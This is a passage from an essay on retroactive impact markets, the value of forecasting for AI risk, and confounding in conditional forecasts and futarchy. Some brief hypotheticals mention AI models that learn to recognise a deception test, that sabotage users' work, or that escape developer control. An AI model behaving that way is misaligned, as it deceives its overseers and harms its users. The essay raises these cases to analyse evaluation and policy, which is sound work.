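SFF (2025) applies a related idea with far more money. It gives about 40 people, called speculators, a combined budget of roughly $20 million to make quick grants. Several of them are well-known AI safety researchers, and the money comes from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A panel later evaluates each grant, and SFF raises or lowers the speculator's budget accordingly. Speculators can't keep any of the money, so their reward is more influence over future grants.

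In SFF's example, Alice has $200,000 and recommends a $50,000 grant, which leaves her with $150,000. The panel later judges the grant to be worth $33,000, measured against the most valuable dollar Tallinn gives in that round. SFF multiplies every grant's judged value by the same number, so that the total equals an amount Tallinn chose. If the multiplier is 3, Alice gets back $99,000 and has $249,000 to spend. If the panel had valued her grant at $10,000, she would have had $180,000.

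Under this formula, Alice's reward depends on how her grant compares with other speculators' grants. If the panel halved the value of every grant and Tallinn kept the total the same, the multiplier would double and nobody's budget would change. The panel also evaluates her grant as early as the next funding round. It may know more about the organisation by then, but it will mostly be judging what the organisation might do with the money. Alice's budget therefore grows when she predicts the opinion of other forecasters.

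*Lightcone Commons*, a funding platform announced in July 2026, has a similar feature. A "direct grantor" who gives a project $10,000 early gets that amount back in their budget if the next round awards the project at least as much. Funders can also enlarge the budgets of grantors whose choices turn out well. The platform expected its first round to distribute $15–25 million, much of it from donors concerned with AI, and planned to announce recommendations by October 22.

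Repayment could help with "funder chicken", which *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), a post from Manifund, describes as each donor holding back in the hope that another will pay. As a commenter on the post pointed out, a small funder who expects repayment has the opposite incentive, and will look for projects that a large funder is likely to support anyway. The benefit is then mostly that projects get funded sooner. The founder of Timaeus, an AI safety research group, told Manifund that its early grant had let the group start months sooner.

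The same post calculates what that grant would have earned in an impact market. Donors using Manifund gave Timaeus $143,000 of the about $600,000 it raised in 2023. In 2026 Timaeus merged into a new organisation, Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, which is 53 times what the group raised in 2023. At that multiple, the $143,000 grant would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million that Manifund's grantors had given to all projects.

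The result depends on the 20% figure: if Timaeus deserved 10% of the credit, the stake would be worth $3.8 million, and if it deserved half, about $19 million. The calculation also treats a grant as the value of past work, although Coefficient Giving was paying for Resolution's future research. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) uses similar reasoning to estimate a tenfold return on $335,000 of grants to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The tenfold figure relies on Manifund's estimate that Apollo raised about $20 million in 2026 for its company, whose investors may have wanted profits as well as safety. Nobody repaid the early donors in either case.

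### Whether anyone will pay

A promise to pay later depends on the funder keeping it, and a funder's priorities can change quickly. Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) describes one such change. Optimism had set aside 859 million OP for retroactive rewards and committed 81.4 million, then paused the programme to evaluate it and concentrate on winning business customers. It expects to release no tokens for such rewards between May 2026 and April 2027. Anyone who did useful work hoping to be rewarded that year will have to wait, perhaps indefinitely.

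After the 2023 round, Alexander asked established charities to treat "buy my impact certificate" as an ordinary grant request. Investors could then study what each charity had funded before, and would not depend on one buyer with $20,000. The 2024 round took a similar approach with its five funders, but Manifund found that this made it less clear how much the funders might pay, which made investing harder. SFF makes payment more certain by settling within months, though the shorter wait gives judges less evidence to assess.

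### Gambles that pay the investor

*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) raises a more serious objection. Investors share in the gains from a project that turns out well, but lose only their stake if it does harm. For example, research might cost $100,000 and have an even chance of doing $1 million of good, by making AI systems more secure, or $3 million of harm, by helping people misuse them. On average, it would do $1 million of harm. But a funder who pays for good results would pay either $1 million or nothing, so the certificate would be worth $500,000 and investors could expect a $400,000 profit.

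Startup investors also lose no more than they put in, so the problem is not unique to charity. But a careful grantmaker would reject this project, and a market would let its founders raise money without the grantmaker's approval. The essay concludes that creating an impact market is itself a risky project, and that donors should pay for such efforts only in advance, so that the people building a market don't profit from the same kind of gamble.

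One remedy is for later funders to pay no more than the project was worth on average when it began, which in this example is nothing. To do that, they would have to estimate the original odds, which is the kind of forecast that paying later was meant to avoid, and a success would tempt them to underestimate the danger. Every potential buyer would also have to follow the rule, because investors need only one who is more optimistic.

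James Payor suggested compulsory insurance instead. Insurers would promise to pay if a certificate's value became negative, and would have to own enough certificates for beneficial work to outweigh the harm. The proposal depends on someone accurately valuing harm as well as good. It would also fail for the largest harms, since no insurer could cover a catastrophe. If a project caused human extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim, so investors would have no financial reason to consider that outcome.

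### A judge who has not seen the outcome

Even an honest and wealthy funder may have to guess what a project was worth. Suppose the $100,000 project in the earlier example aims to build a method for detecting deception in AI models. Three years later the funder can see whether the method works in tests and whether companies use it, but not whether it will prevent a catastrophe. If the funder thinks there is a 10% chance that the method is worth $1 million and a 90% chance that it is worth nothing, they will pay $100,000. The investors who paid about $15,000 at the start were predicting the funder's estimate.

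The 2023 judges faced the same difficulty with a much simpler project. They knew that 60 students had come to Morawski's workshops instead of the expected 10, but the workshops' value depended on what those students would do with their lives. Alexander tried assuming that the workshops would run for three years, that 5% of students would become committed to the movement, and that about half of those would have joined anyway. If one of the others gave away a tenth of their income and another had a useful career, the project might be worth $100,000 or more. He distrusted this estimate, and most of the judges valued the project at between $5,000 and $10,000.

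Advocates can reply that the judges still knew more than the investors had. Many projects never finish, or produce something nobody wants, and a later funder can avoid paying for those. The funder can also resell the certificate to someone who will know even more. Manifund's retrospective extends this reasoning to suggest that the final buyer will probably be God or a future superintelligence that shares human goals.

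Until such a buyer appears, each owner can profit only by guessing what the next one will pay. In a discussion of *Certificates of impact*, one commenter compared this to a beauty contest in which people vote for whoever they expect others to choose, and warned that sellers would put their effort into marketing. The commenter proposed that each new buyer should refund the previous owner and pay any increase to the person who did the work. That rule would remove speculators' incentive to hype projects, but another participant objected that it would also remove their incentive to find good projects early.

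## The sceptical case: the uncertainty is moved, and few decisions have changed

Sceptics doubt that these proposals give AI safety workers real feedback. Strategy depends on judging what near-term events mean for the chance of catastrophe, and nobody can score that judgment, even when forecasts of the events themselves can be scored. Some sceptics also point out that donors have spent tens of millions of dollars on forecasting, yet its supporters can publicly name few decisions that it changed.

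### The part that nobody scores

Suppose C is an incident before 2030 in which an AI system escapes its developer's control, and U is human extinction from AI by 2100. The identity from the first section connects them:

P(U) = P(C)P(U|C) + P(not C)P(U|not C)

An organiser can score P(C) in 2030, but cannot score the conditional forecasts, P(U|C) and P(U|not C), until 2100. A government deciding how to respond to the incident would need those forecasts straight away.

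Two forecasters, Nina and Omar, both give the incident a 20% chance. Nina thinks it would show that control is failing, so she puts extinction at 10% if it happens and 2.5% if it does not. Omar thinks it would frighten governments into acting, so he says 2% if it happens and 4.5% if it does not. Both therefore start with the same overall forecast:

Nina: 0.20 × 10% + 0.80 × 2.5% = 4%

Omar: 0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 4.5% = 4%

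Nina and Omar will get identical Brier scores in 2030, 0.64 if the incident happens and 0.04 if it does not. Yet after an incident, Nina would advise the government that the danger had more than doubled, and Omar would advise that it had halved. The concerned participants in FRI's adversarial collaboration disagreed with each other in this way about deadly AI incidents.

The logarithmic score makes the gap exact. A forecaster who gives a probability to C and U both happening gets the logarithm of that probability if they do, and it splits in two:

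log P(C and U) = log P(C) + log P(U|C)

The organiser can award the first term in 2030, but the second only when the ultimate question resolves. Both forecasters think there is an 80% chance that the incident never happens, in which case the organiser can never score P(U|C).

Even waiting until 2100 would not help much, because people can compare the two forecasts only if humanity survives. Suppose the incident happens and humanity does survive. Nina gave survival a 90% chance and Omar gave it 98%, so an observer who began with equal confidence in the two should end up only 52% confident in Omar (0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.90)).

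A current example is the dashboard introduced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), on which four leading AI models forecast catastrophes. In September, the models' median forecast was that the best AI system would score 176 on an index of AI capabilities on March 10, 2027. They put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030 at 0.47%. When each model assumed a capability score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, the risk rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. Anyone will be able to check the capability forecast in March, but nobody will be able to check the factor of 1.42. Reaching the end of 2030 without such a catastrophe would be weak evidence about that factor, since this outcome is more than 99% likely under both forecasts.

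Supporters can plausibly answer that good near-term forecasters probably judge the links well too, but near-term scores have not yet helped to choose between the main camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* followed up 169 people who had made forecasts in 2022. On 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, although the experts had given several times higher estimates of the long-run risk from AI.

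The objection is weaker when both sides agree on how likely catastrophe would be if the forecast event happened. In FRI's hypothetical example, Alice and Bob both thought explosive economic growth would make catastrophe about 90% likely, and disagreed only about whether that growth would happen. Scoring their growth forecasts would settle the disagreement, but it would not show whether the 90% estimate they shared was correct.

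### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have long dealt with misleading proxies. They often cannot wait to see whether patients live longer, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. They call this a surrogate endpoint.

In the 1980s doctors knew that people who had survived a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produced extra, irregular beats. Many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, expecting them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its researchers first checked that a drug suppressed each patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned patients to continue with the drug or take a placebo. Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, more than doubled the death rate. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them died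 (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%).

The doctors were right that irregular beats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed them. But they wrongly inferred that suppressing the beats would prevent deaths, when the drugs could themselves set off fatal heart rhythms. An AI company could make a similar mistake. If models that fail a test for deception tend to be dangerous, the company might train its models until they pass. The training could make the models honest or teach them to recognise the test, and the test results would look the same either way.

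The CAST researchers found the mistake within a couple of years because they could count deaths. Medicine kept using surrogates afterwards, and defenders of forecasting can fairly point out that some of them work. Statisticians validate a surrogate by checking, across many finished trials, whether the treatments that improved it most also improved the final outcome most. In colon cancer, they pooled 18 trials with about 20,900 patients and found that a treatment's effect on relapse and death within three years was a good guide to its effect on survival at five years. That result justifies using the earlier measure for similar treatments, though the relationship might not hold for a drug that works in a new way.

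### What could stand in for past trials

AI safety has no finished trials of this kind, because no AI system has caused a global catastrophe and no safeguard has been seen to prevent one. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, draws the conclusion in its title from such gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to persuade a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or a subjective estimate, and that each method requires the two to share some basic assumptions. They object only to using the probabilities in public policy, where a government may have to ask people to give up something valuable, such as openly available AI models, because of a risk those people do not believe in. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, so a foundation that trusts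 its own forecasters could act on an estimate that would be a poor basis for a law.

A partial substitute is to practise on conditional questions that resolve sooner. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that AI-assisted fraud rises within two years if a new model passes some test within six months, and the chance if it doesn't. Hundreds of these questions could resolve by 2030, which would show organisers who answers them well. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that the models FRI tested on conditional questions about a year earlier did significantly worse. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the models were still behind top superforecasters. FRI is working on a better measure.

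FRI is also trying Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game and play it forward many times to see how often an outcome follows from a given event, which they can't do with real history.

Either approach would test the forecaster, but would not validate a particular indicator of extinction the way the pooled trials validated relapse as a guide to survival from colon cancer. Someone could judge Freeciv and fraud very well and still be wrong about how much an AI system escaping in 2029 would change the chance of extinction by 2100. A funder could reasonably give more weight to a forecaster who had passed such tests, but would still be relying on that skill carrying over to a kind of event nobody has seen.

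### The case for ending the funding

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (April 2026), Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on the play-money site Manifold, wrote that he knew of almost no case in which a forecast had demonstrably improved an important decision. He estimated that donors connected with effective altruism had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. For the movement's other causes, he could point to hundreds of millions of hens out of cages, about 200,000 lives saved by malaria nets, and AI bills that had passed or nearly passed.

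Abramovitch also noted that most of the money had gone to platforms, tools and tournaments. If forecasts were as useful as their supporters believed, he argued, people would be paying teams of forecasters to answer important questions, or subsidising markets on them. He accepted that donors should sometimes fund long shots, but only if they stop when these fail. He attributed the continued funding to a culture in which people who like being right enjoy forecasting as a game, and in which moving a market from 57% to 53% can feel like improving the world.

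Abramovitch's $100 million is a rough figure, but his question about what the money achieved would remain even if the total were half that. He did not itemise the sum, and he later gave a figure of about $125 million. The Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy he had listed as receiving millions, replied that it had received no such sum and earned most of its income from clients. Another participant in the debate estimated that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, had made about $50 million in forecasting grants over nearly a decade.

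Defenders of forecasting platforms compared them with Wikipedia, which has done far more good than hiring a team of encyclopedia writers would have. Abramovitch replied that Manifold had raised about $6 million, or around $6,000 per daily user. He thought charitable spending should meet a higher standard.

Abramovitch's standard is hard for any work on AI risk to meet. He counts AI laws as tangible results, but nobody has seen whether they make a catastrophe less likely, so they are proxies too, as are forecasts that ministers act on. Malaria charities can measure deaths, so most AI safety work compares badly with them, as forecasting does. The fairer comparison is with other AI research and policy groups, and his argument would then be that forecasters have fewer intermediate successes.

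### The reply from FRI

In his reply, Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, similarly suggested that funders compare FRI with organisations such as Our World in Data, which publishes statistics, and GovAI, which studies AI policy. The benefits of such research are widely spread and hard to measure. He said that FRI had informed AI companies' policies on developing more capable models, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at US and UK government agencies. Most of the details are confidential.

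Rosenberg's clearest public example is a call for proposals from Coefficient Giving to develop better AI benchmarks. Forecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament had expected AI models to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and had shown that progress on those benchmarks did little to explain why people disagreed about AI's effects. Rosenberg was told that these findings helped inspire the call, and Coefficient Giving cites the tournament in its public description. He also listed citations in the *International AI Safety Report*, several newspapers and reports by the research organisation RAND.

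Rosenberg wrote that forecasting's impact had been "far from the dream I've long had for it". Forecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and FRI had not yet identified which experts to trust. It had also struggled to fit its policy forecasts to what decision-makers needed. He thought forecasts worked best alongside detailed research reports, but these often did not exist. He was unsure whether the work would have enough impact, but expected AI models to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper.

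Abramovitch was not persuaded. He warned that people whose jobs depend on forecasting will tend to overrate it, and offered to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the private cases. He also suggested that FRI estimate how much each changed decision was worth and how much FRI had raised the chance of the change. That would be sensible, but FRI would be estimating its own effect on decisions whose value nobody can observe.

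### What outsiders can check

People cite FRI's work and Coefficient Giving credits the tournament, both of which anyone can check, but no one can confirm that the funder would have ignored benchmarks without the tournament. The example is also modest, because the forecasts helped the funder see that it needed better measures of AI progress but did not show which safeguard to support.

AI companies have hired forecasters too. The post *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* reports that OpenAI did so before releasing GPT-4, and that Google DeepMind hired forecasters from the Swift Centre. According to its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI wanted to know whether the release would push competitors to rush. The forecasters expected that a further six-month delay and a quieter announcement would reduce this pressure. OpenAI published their conclusion along with the model, but did not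 report changing the release date because of it. The post argues that outsiders see too little of the reasoning behind such forecasts to improve their own picture of the world.

The debate produced one specific example of a changed plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had used markets on nuclear war to set a threshold for evacuating Lighthaven, a conference venue in California, and to decide how many emergency supplies to keep there. Abramovitch found this interesting but did not change his mind. Another participant pointed out that such markets probably understate the danger, because traders have little reason to bet on an event that may make money worthless.

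Larger claims are much harder to verify. One participant had thought it about 70% likely that prediction markets influenced Joe Biden's withdrawal from the 2024 presidential race. They lowered this to 42% after hearing about a book on the episode, which reported that the main people involved followed the polls closely and paid no attention to the markets. Eva Vivalt of the Social Science Prediction Platform, who joined the debate, knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts improve decisions, though she was working on one.

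Even evidence that forecasts had influenced decisions would not show that the decisions were better. One critic of Rosenberg's reply thought that superforecasters badly underestimate the risk of extinction, and that a company that took FRI's advice might therefore have adopted weaker safety rules. Rosenberg responded that FRI's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and experts tend to agree. Their agreement makes the advice less controversial, but both groups could still be wrong.

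### Forecasts that nobody acts on

Some people in the field accept that few decisions have changed, but blame the decision-makers. In *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Hanson discussed Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock's observation that companies and governments spend huge sums on forecasts and almost nothing on checking their accuracy. Such an organisation may want forecasts for reasons other than accuracy, such as supporting a plan it has already chosen.

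A supplier of forecasting software has seen much the same since 2006 in its work with more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. Its founder says that clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because managers ignored the results, and never because the forecasts were inaccurate. A manager who acted on a forecast of a late product launch, for example, might have had to admit a mistake. The supplier has an obvious interest in blaming its customers, but its account does explain how accurate forecasts could go unused.

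Sempere, who writes a newsletter about forecasting, describes a related weakness in prediction markets in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*. A bet on an AI policy question gives nobody the means or the obligation to act, whereas buying new shares in a start-up is a prediction that it will succeed and also helps to fund it. Abaluck's plan would deal with this by requiring companies to pause when a forecast crossed a threshold, though regulators would have to agree to the rule before they knew the forecasts.

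The Swift Centre tried a gentler remedy in February 2026. It published forecasts for five AI scenarios, on subjects including autonomous weapons and jobs, and invited people to turn them into advice for a named political leader. The organiser believed most AI policy papers avoid hard practical choices, and that an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. So entrants used a four-page template based on the kind of brief officials send to ministers. The centre received 29 entries, including one on protecting India from a crash in the AI chip market and one on Britain's rules for autonomous weapons.

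Judges with government and military experience graded the entries, and the centre planned to help the best entrants reach decision-makers. The organiser said policy requires predicting what is likely to happen and how an intervention would change it. The centre's forecasters made the first prediction, while entrants had to argue for their own recommendations. The competition shows that people can quickly turn forecasts into usable advice, but there is no public example yet of a leader taking that advice. The centre says it is also advising a British minister's team on a central policy, but the results are not yet public.

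Some forecasters don't expect their forecasts to guide decisions directly. In *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, Eli Lifland predicted that the best-funded AI forecasting tournament he knew of would have little impact. Each question attracted only 25 to 35 forecasters, and much of the skill lay in extending trends. He later helped write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and told Abramovitch that he was more excited about such work because it can give people new ways of thinking. He still runs an annual survey of AI forecasts to show whether progress is faster than people expected and who predicts it best. He thought it was a close call whether to repeat it in 2026, although setting it up took him only 18 hours.

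### What funders have decided

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, closed its Forecasting Fund on March 30, 2026, before Abramovitch published his argument. The fund had made about $15.9 million in grants in 2025. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* had offered $8–10 million for work on AI forecasting and sound reasoning, but in late February the organisation told applicants that it would support fewer projects than planned. Sempere wrote in April that a grant connected with his newsletter would not be renewed.

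Coefficient Giving did not explain the closure in either notice, so the closure is weak evidence that the funder shares Abramovitch's view. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other programmes, including one on AI. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but expected at least $5 million a year in forecasting grants to continue. EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund, which started with only about $1 million. The new fund will focus mainly on AI safety and governance, but EA Funds also lists forecasting among the fields it will support. At both organisations, forecasters will now compete for money with people who work on AI safety directly.

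## Do conditional forecasts and prices measure causes?

Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone who is choosing a policy. P(disaster | policy) is the chance of disaster in futures where the policy goes ahead. Governments often adopt policies in response to something that also affects the risk of disaster, so these futures may be unusually dangerous or unusually safe regardless of the policy's effect.

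### A law that follows a shock

In a hypothetical example, a law would halve the risk of an AI disaster, and there is a 2% chance of a shock, such as the discovery that popular AI models are sabotaging their users' work. The law has a 50% chance of passing after a shock and a 0.5% chance otherwise. Without the law, the risk of disaster is 60% after a shock and 8% otherwise. With the law, the risk is 30% after a shock and 4% otherwise.

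The law passes in 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 1.49% of futures, and about two-thirds of those contain a shock (0.01 ÷ 0.0149 = 67%). Only about 1% of the futures without the law contain one. So

P(disaster | law) = 0.67 × 30% + 0.33 × 4% = 21%

P(disaster | no law) = 0.01 × 60% + 0.99 × 8% = 8.5%

Anyone who took the difference as the law's effect would think it more than doubled the risk. To find the causal effect, one has to keep the chance of a shock at 2% and change only the law. Statisticians write "do(law)" for a law that someone imposes whatever the circumstances:

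P(disaster | do(law)) = 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 4% = 4.5%

P(disaster | do(no law)) = 0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 8% = 9.0%

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (2026) describes a real forecast with the same structure. A staff member posing as a senior policymaker asked the AI model Claude Opus 5 for the probability of an event caused mainly by AI that did more than $1 billion in damage. The model's forecast was 62% if the US legislated a pause in training the most advanced models before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. It gave such a law only a 1.5% chance. Its explanation was that a government that favoured fast AI development would reverse itself within weeks only after a severe shock, which would also make large damages likely. FutureSearch thought the answer was well reasoned but addressed the wrong question.

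The bias can also make a policy look better than it is. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* describes a dress law that a president will sign only after seeing early evidence that sales of Crocs shoes are booming. Bettors could rightly put the chance of very high sales at 10% if the law passes and 5% if it does not, even if the law itself does not increase sales. In an election example from *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 2 in 7 whichever candidate someone installs as president, but conditioning on who wins the vote gives different figures.

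The 1996 Iowa prices that favoured other Republicans over Bob Dole may have had the same weakness. A less popular candidate would probably have won the nomination only after doing unexpectedly well with voters. The price conditional on that nomination could therefore have been high even if replacing Dole would not have helped the party.

Forecasters can remove the bias if they know where it comes from. In the shock example, they could give separate forecasts for futures with and without a shock, then average them with weights of 2% and 98%. But they would have to think of every event that might influence both the law and the danger.

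Sudden news sometimes offers another way to estimate an effect. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) looked at how the market price for the Democrats winning an election moved as their candidate, Platner, became more or less likely to drop out. If news raised the chance of his dropping out by 30 percentage points and the party's chance of winning by 3, his departure would appear to raise the party's chance by 10 points, which was roughly the post's estimate. As the post acknowledges, this assumes that the news did not change the party's prospects in any other way. That assumption would usually fail for AI laws, because news that makes one more likely will often be news about AI's dangers.

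### Putting the market in charge

Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias and listed it in his 2002 slides on conditional markets. One of his answers is to let the market make the decision, as in futarchy, so that outside events can affect the choice only through prices. Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, uses an example with two coins to argue that this does not solve the problem.

Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that lands the same way every time, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has a contract that pays $1 if it lands heads. When trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds everyone who bet on the other.

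Coin A is the better choice by one percentage point, but traders have a reason to pay more for coin B. If B always lands heads, its buyers will collect $1. If someone discovers that it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A, and B's buyers will get their money back. Because they get a refund instead of a loss, they can pay well over 59 cents and still expect a profit.

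Bolton Bailey tested this with a real market in which traders would learn, 24 hours before the close, which kind of coin B was. According to Dynomight, traders bid B far above A, although everyone knew that A was more likely to land heads. By the close, prices reflected the coins' true chances, so the organiser could flip B if it was the heads coin and A otherwise, which gives heads 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 84% of the time. Anyone who had used the earlier prices to choose a coin that day would have picked the worse one.

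Dynomight then proposed rules under which the bias could last until the close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that trading ends at once and a 1 in 30 chance that the organiser reveals whether coin B is a heads coin or a tails coin, so the two events are equally likely to come first. Buyers of B get a refund only if the organiser reveals a tails coin before trading ends, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.41 = 20.5%. A fair price for B is therefore 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or about 74 cents. If trading ends first, the organiser flips B even though A is more likely to land heads. That lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the same rules could cause a much larger mistake. If B had only a 45% chance of being a heads coin, its fair price would be 62 cents, still above A's 60.

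Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices are badly biased in both versions. He blames new information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. He thinks organisations can usually avoid this by announcing a decision just before they make it, and by allowing trades from people who know what the decision-maker knows. If the date is uncertain, they can open a new market before each possible decision, with coin A, coin B and waiting as the options. Coin B would then be worth 59 cents, because no new information could arrive between the trade and the flip.

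Traders also learn from each other's bids. One commenter on Dynomight's argument replied that this should not lead to the wrong choice, because buyers can rely on others to investigate coin B only while its price is too low for the organiser to flip it. Whoever makes B the highest-priced coin risks paying for a tails coin, so they should buy only if they believe B is the better choice. Dynomight agreed that someone who knew they were making the last bid would bid honestly, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last moment.

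In another exchange, a commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, imagined a corporate raider who takes over a company, dismisses its chief executive and ruins the share price. A market conditional on the dismissal would make the chief executive look valuable. Hanson proposed making the market conditional on the board approving a dismissal, which the board does control. By the same reasoning, a market on pausing AI training should be conditional on a vote for a particular bill, because training might also stop after a war or a shortage of chips.

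Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias*, also on Overcoming Bias, argues that the problem is rare. In one example, the board knows exactly what the shares would be worth under each option, traders do not, and prices are higher for the option of keeping a chief executive whom the board should dismiss. Hanson then varies the relationship between the two possible share values and finds that the option with the higher price is usually the better one. However, these cases are imagined, not sampled from real decisions. He says that the bias arises only when decision-makers use information that the prices do not reflect. AI companies often have such information, because they test models before anyone outside can use them.

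*Mantic Monday*, Alexander's January 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, suggests an alternative for decisions that are still far off. Traders today would bet on what the conditional prices will be on the eve of the decision, when everyone will know whether the shock has happened. In the AI law example, those prices will be 30% with the law and 60% without it if there has been a shock, and 4% and 8% otherwise. Weighted by today's chance of a shock, they average 4.5% with the law and 9.0% without it, exactly the causal figures. Alexander points out that this fails if the people deciding know something that traders still don't on the eve. For instance, voters may each have private signs that the economy is improving before any statistics show it.

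### Superstitions and attacks

Another critic of futarchy argued in 2026 that traders can create the bias without any outside event. In the critic's example, the proposal is a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, a monument to prosperity that would slightly reduce national welfare. If traders believe that a country approves such monuments mainly in good times, they would take approval as a sign of a strong economy. That would raise the price of welfare conditional on approval and make approval more likely. Conversely, an economic rescue package could fail because traders would take its approval as a sign of a coming crisis.

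Suppose, in the critic's model, that good and bad times are equally likely and welfare is 0.5 higher in good times. If the market approves the bull with probability 60% in good times and 40% in bad, the chance of good times is 60% given approval and 40% given rejection. This difference adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the gap between the two prices, so the market would approve the bull even if it reduced welfare by 0.05. Traders who bet only on the bull's effect, ignoring what the decision indicates about the economy, would lose money. The critic calls futarchy "parasitic" because traders would profit by betting on the economy while the public paid for the bull.

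The model assumes that approval is more likely in good times and does not show how often traders would settle on such a belief. If good economic news raised both prices equally, the gap would not move and traders could infer nothing about the economy from approval. The critic's real-world evidence is limited and comes from Ford in the mid-2000s. Employees bet on how well proposed car features would do in market research if Ford chose to test them. They were too optimistic about features with low and middling prices, perhaps because they assumed managers would test a feature only if it had some merit, though ordinary optimism could also explain the result.

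A proposer can also exploit the gap between price and effect. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes a request for $600,000 to run an advertising campaign. The campaign will be worth $1.2 million to the organisation if a major cryptocurrency exchange joins, which is 20% likely, and $100,000 if it does not. Its average value is therefore $320,000, so paying for it now would lose $280,000 on average. But if the exchange might answer during trading, the proposal is more likely to pass in cases where the exchange joins, which raises the "pass" price. The organisation would gain if the proposal passed only after the exchange agreed to join, but the high price may cause it to pass without that agreement. Proposers therefore have a reason to submit plans before settling the details.

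Another attack works by making rejection worse. Suppose a company asks an organisation to renew its contract for $500,000, although the company's services are worth only $100,000, and threatens to withdraw its support if the organisation refuses. Traders value the organisation's token at 0.99 if the proposal passes. The threat lowers the "fail" price from 1.00 to 0.965, so the proposal clears a 2% hurdle. The prices are right about this single decision, because refusing would cost the organisation more than accepting, but they leave out the benefit of being known to refuse threats. A company could similarly oppose an AI safety bill by threatening to leave the country if the bill passed.

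A third proposer promises useful work for $300,000, and doing it would cost $180,000. If sceptics sell few enough "pass" tokens, the proposer can buy them all at an inflated price, lose $120,000 on them and skip the work. If sceptics sell enough to push that loss above $180,000, it is cheaper to do the work, which makes the tokens worth what the proposer paid.

One reader replied that traders would mark such proposals down more than these examples suggest. A proposal that wasted 1–2% of an organisation's value might lower the "pass" price by 5–10%, because traders would expect more waste to follow. Human reviewers could reject vague, conditional or threatening proposals, though according to the post, dishonest reviewers could approve their own.

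### Leaving some decisions to chance

Refunds also give traders a reason to lie. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind power, depending on which has the higher market forecast of making a profit. The forecast is 2 in 3 for solar and 2 in 5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a 1 in 3 chance. If the expert reports this honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast did not change. If the expert also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast. The false claim about wind is never checked because the company doesn't invest in wind. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites an earlier result of this kind, by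 Othman and Sandholm, as a reason why it is still hard to use markets to make real decisions.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, proved in 2011 what it takes to remove this incentive. They call a decision market strictly proper if each forecast earns the best expected score only when it is honest, whatever the final chances of choosing each option turn out to be. Their theorem says that a scoring rule with this property exists if and only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. One such rule takes any strictly proper score and divides it by the probability of the chosen option:

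decision score = ordinary score ÷ probability of choosing that option

If the decision-maker has a 1% chance of choosing an option, forecasts about that option are scored only one time in a hundred, but the score is multiplied by a hundred. The two effects cancel, so a forecaster expects the same reward as if the decision-maker could try every option and check every forecast. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will prepare for every question if the assistant might choose any of them and gives more weight to the ones rarely chosen.

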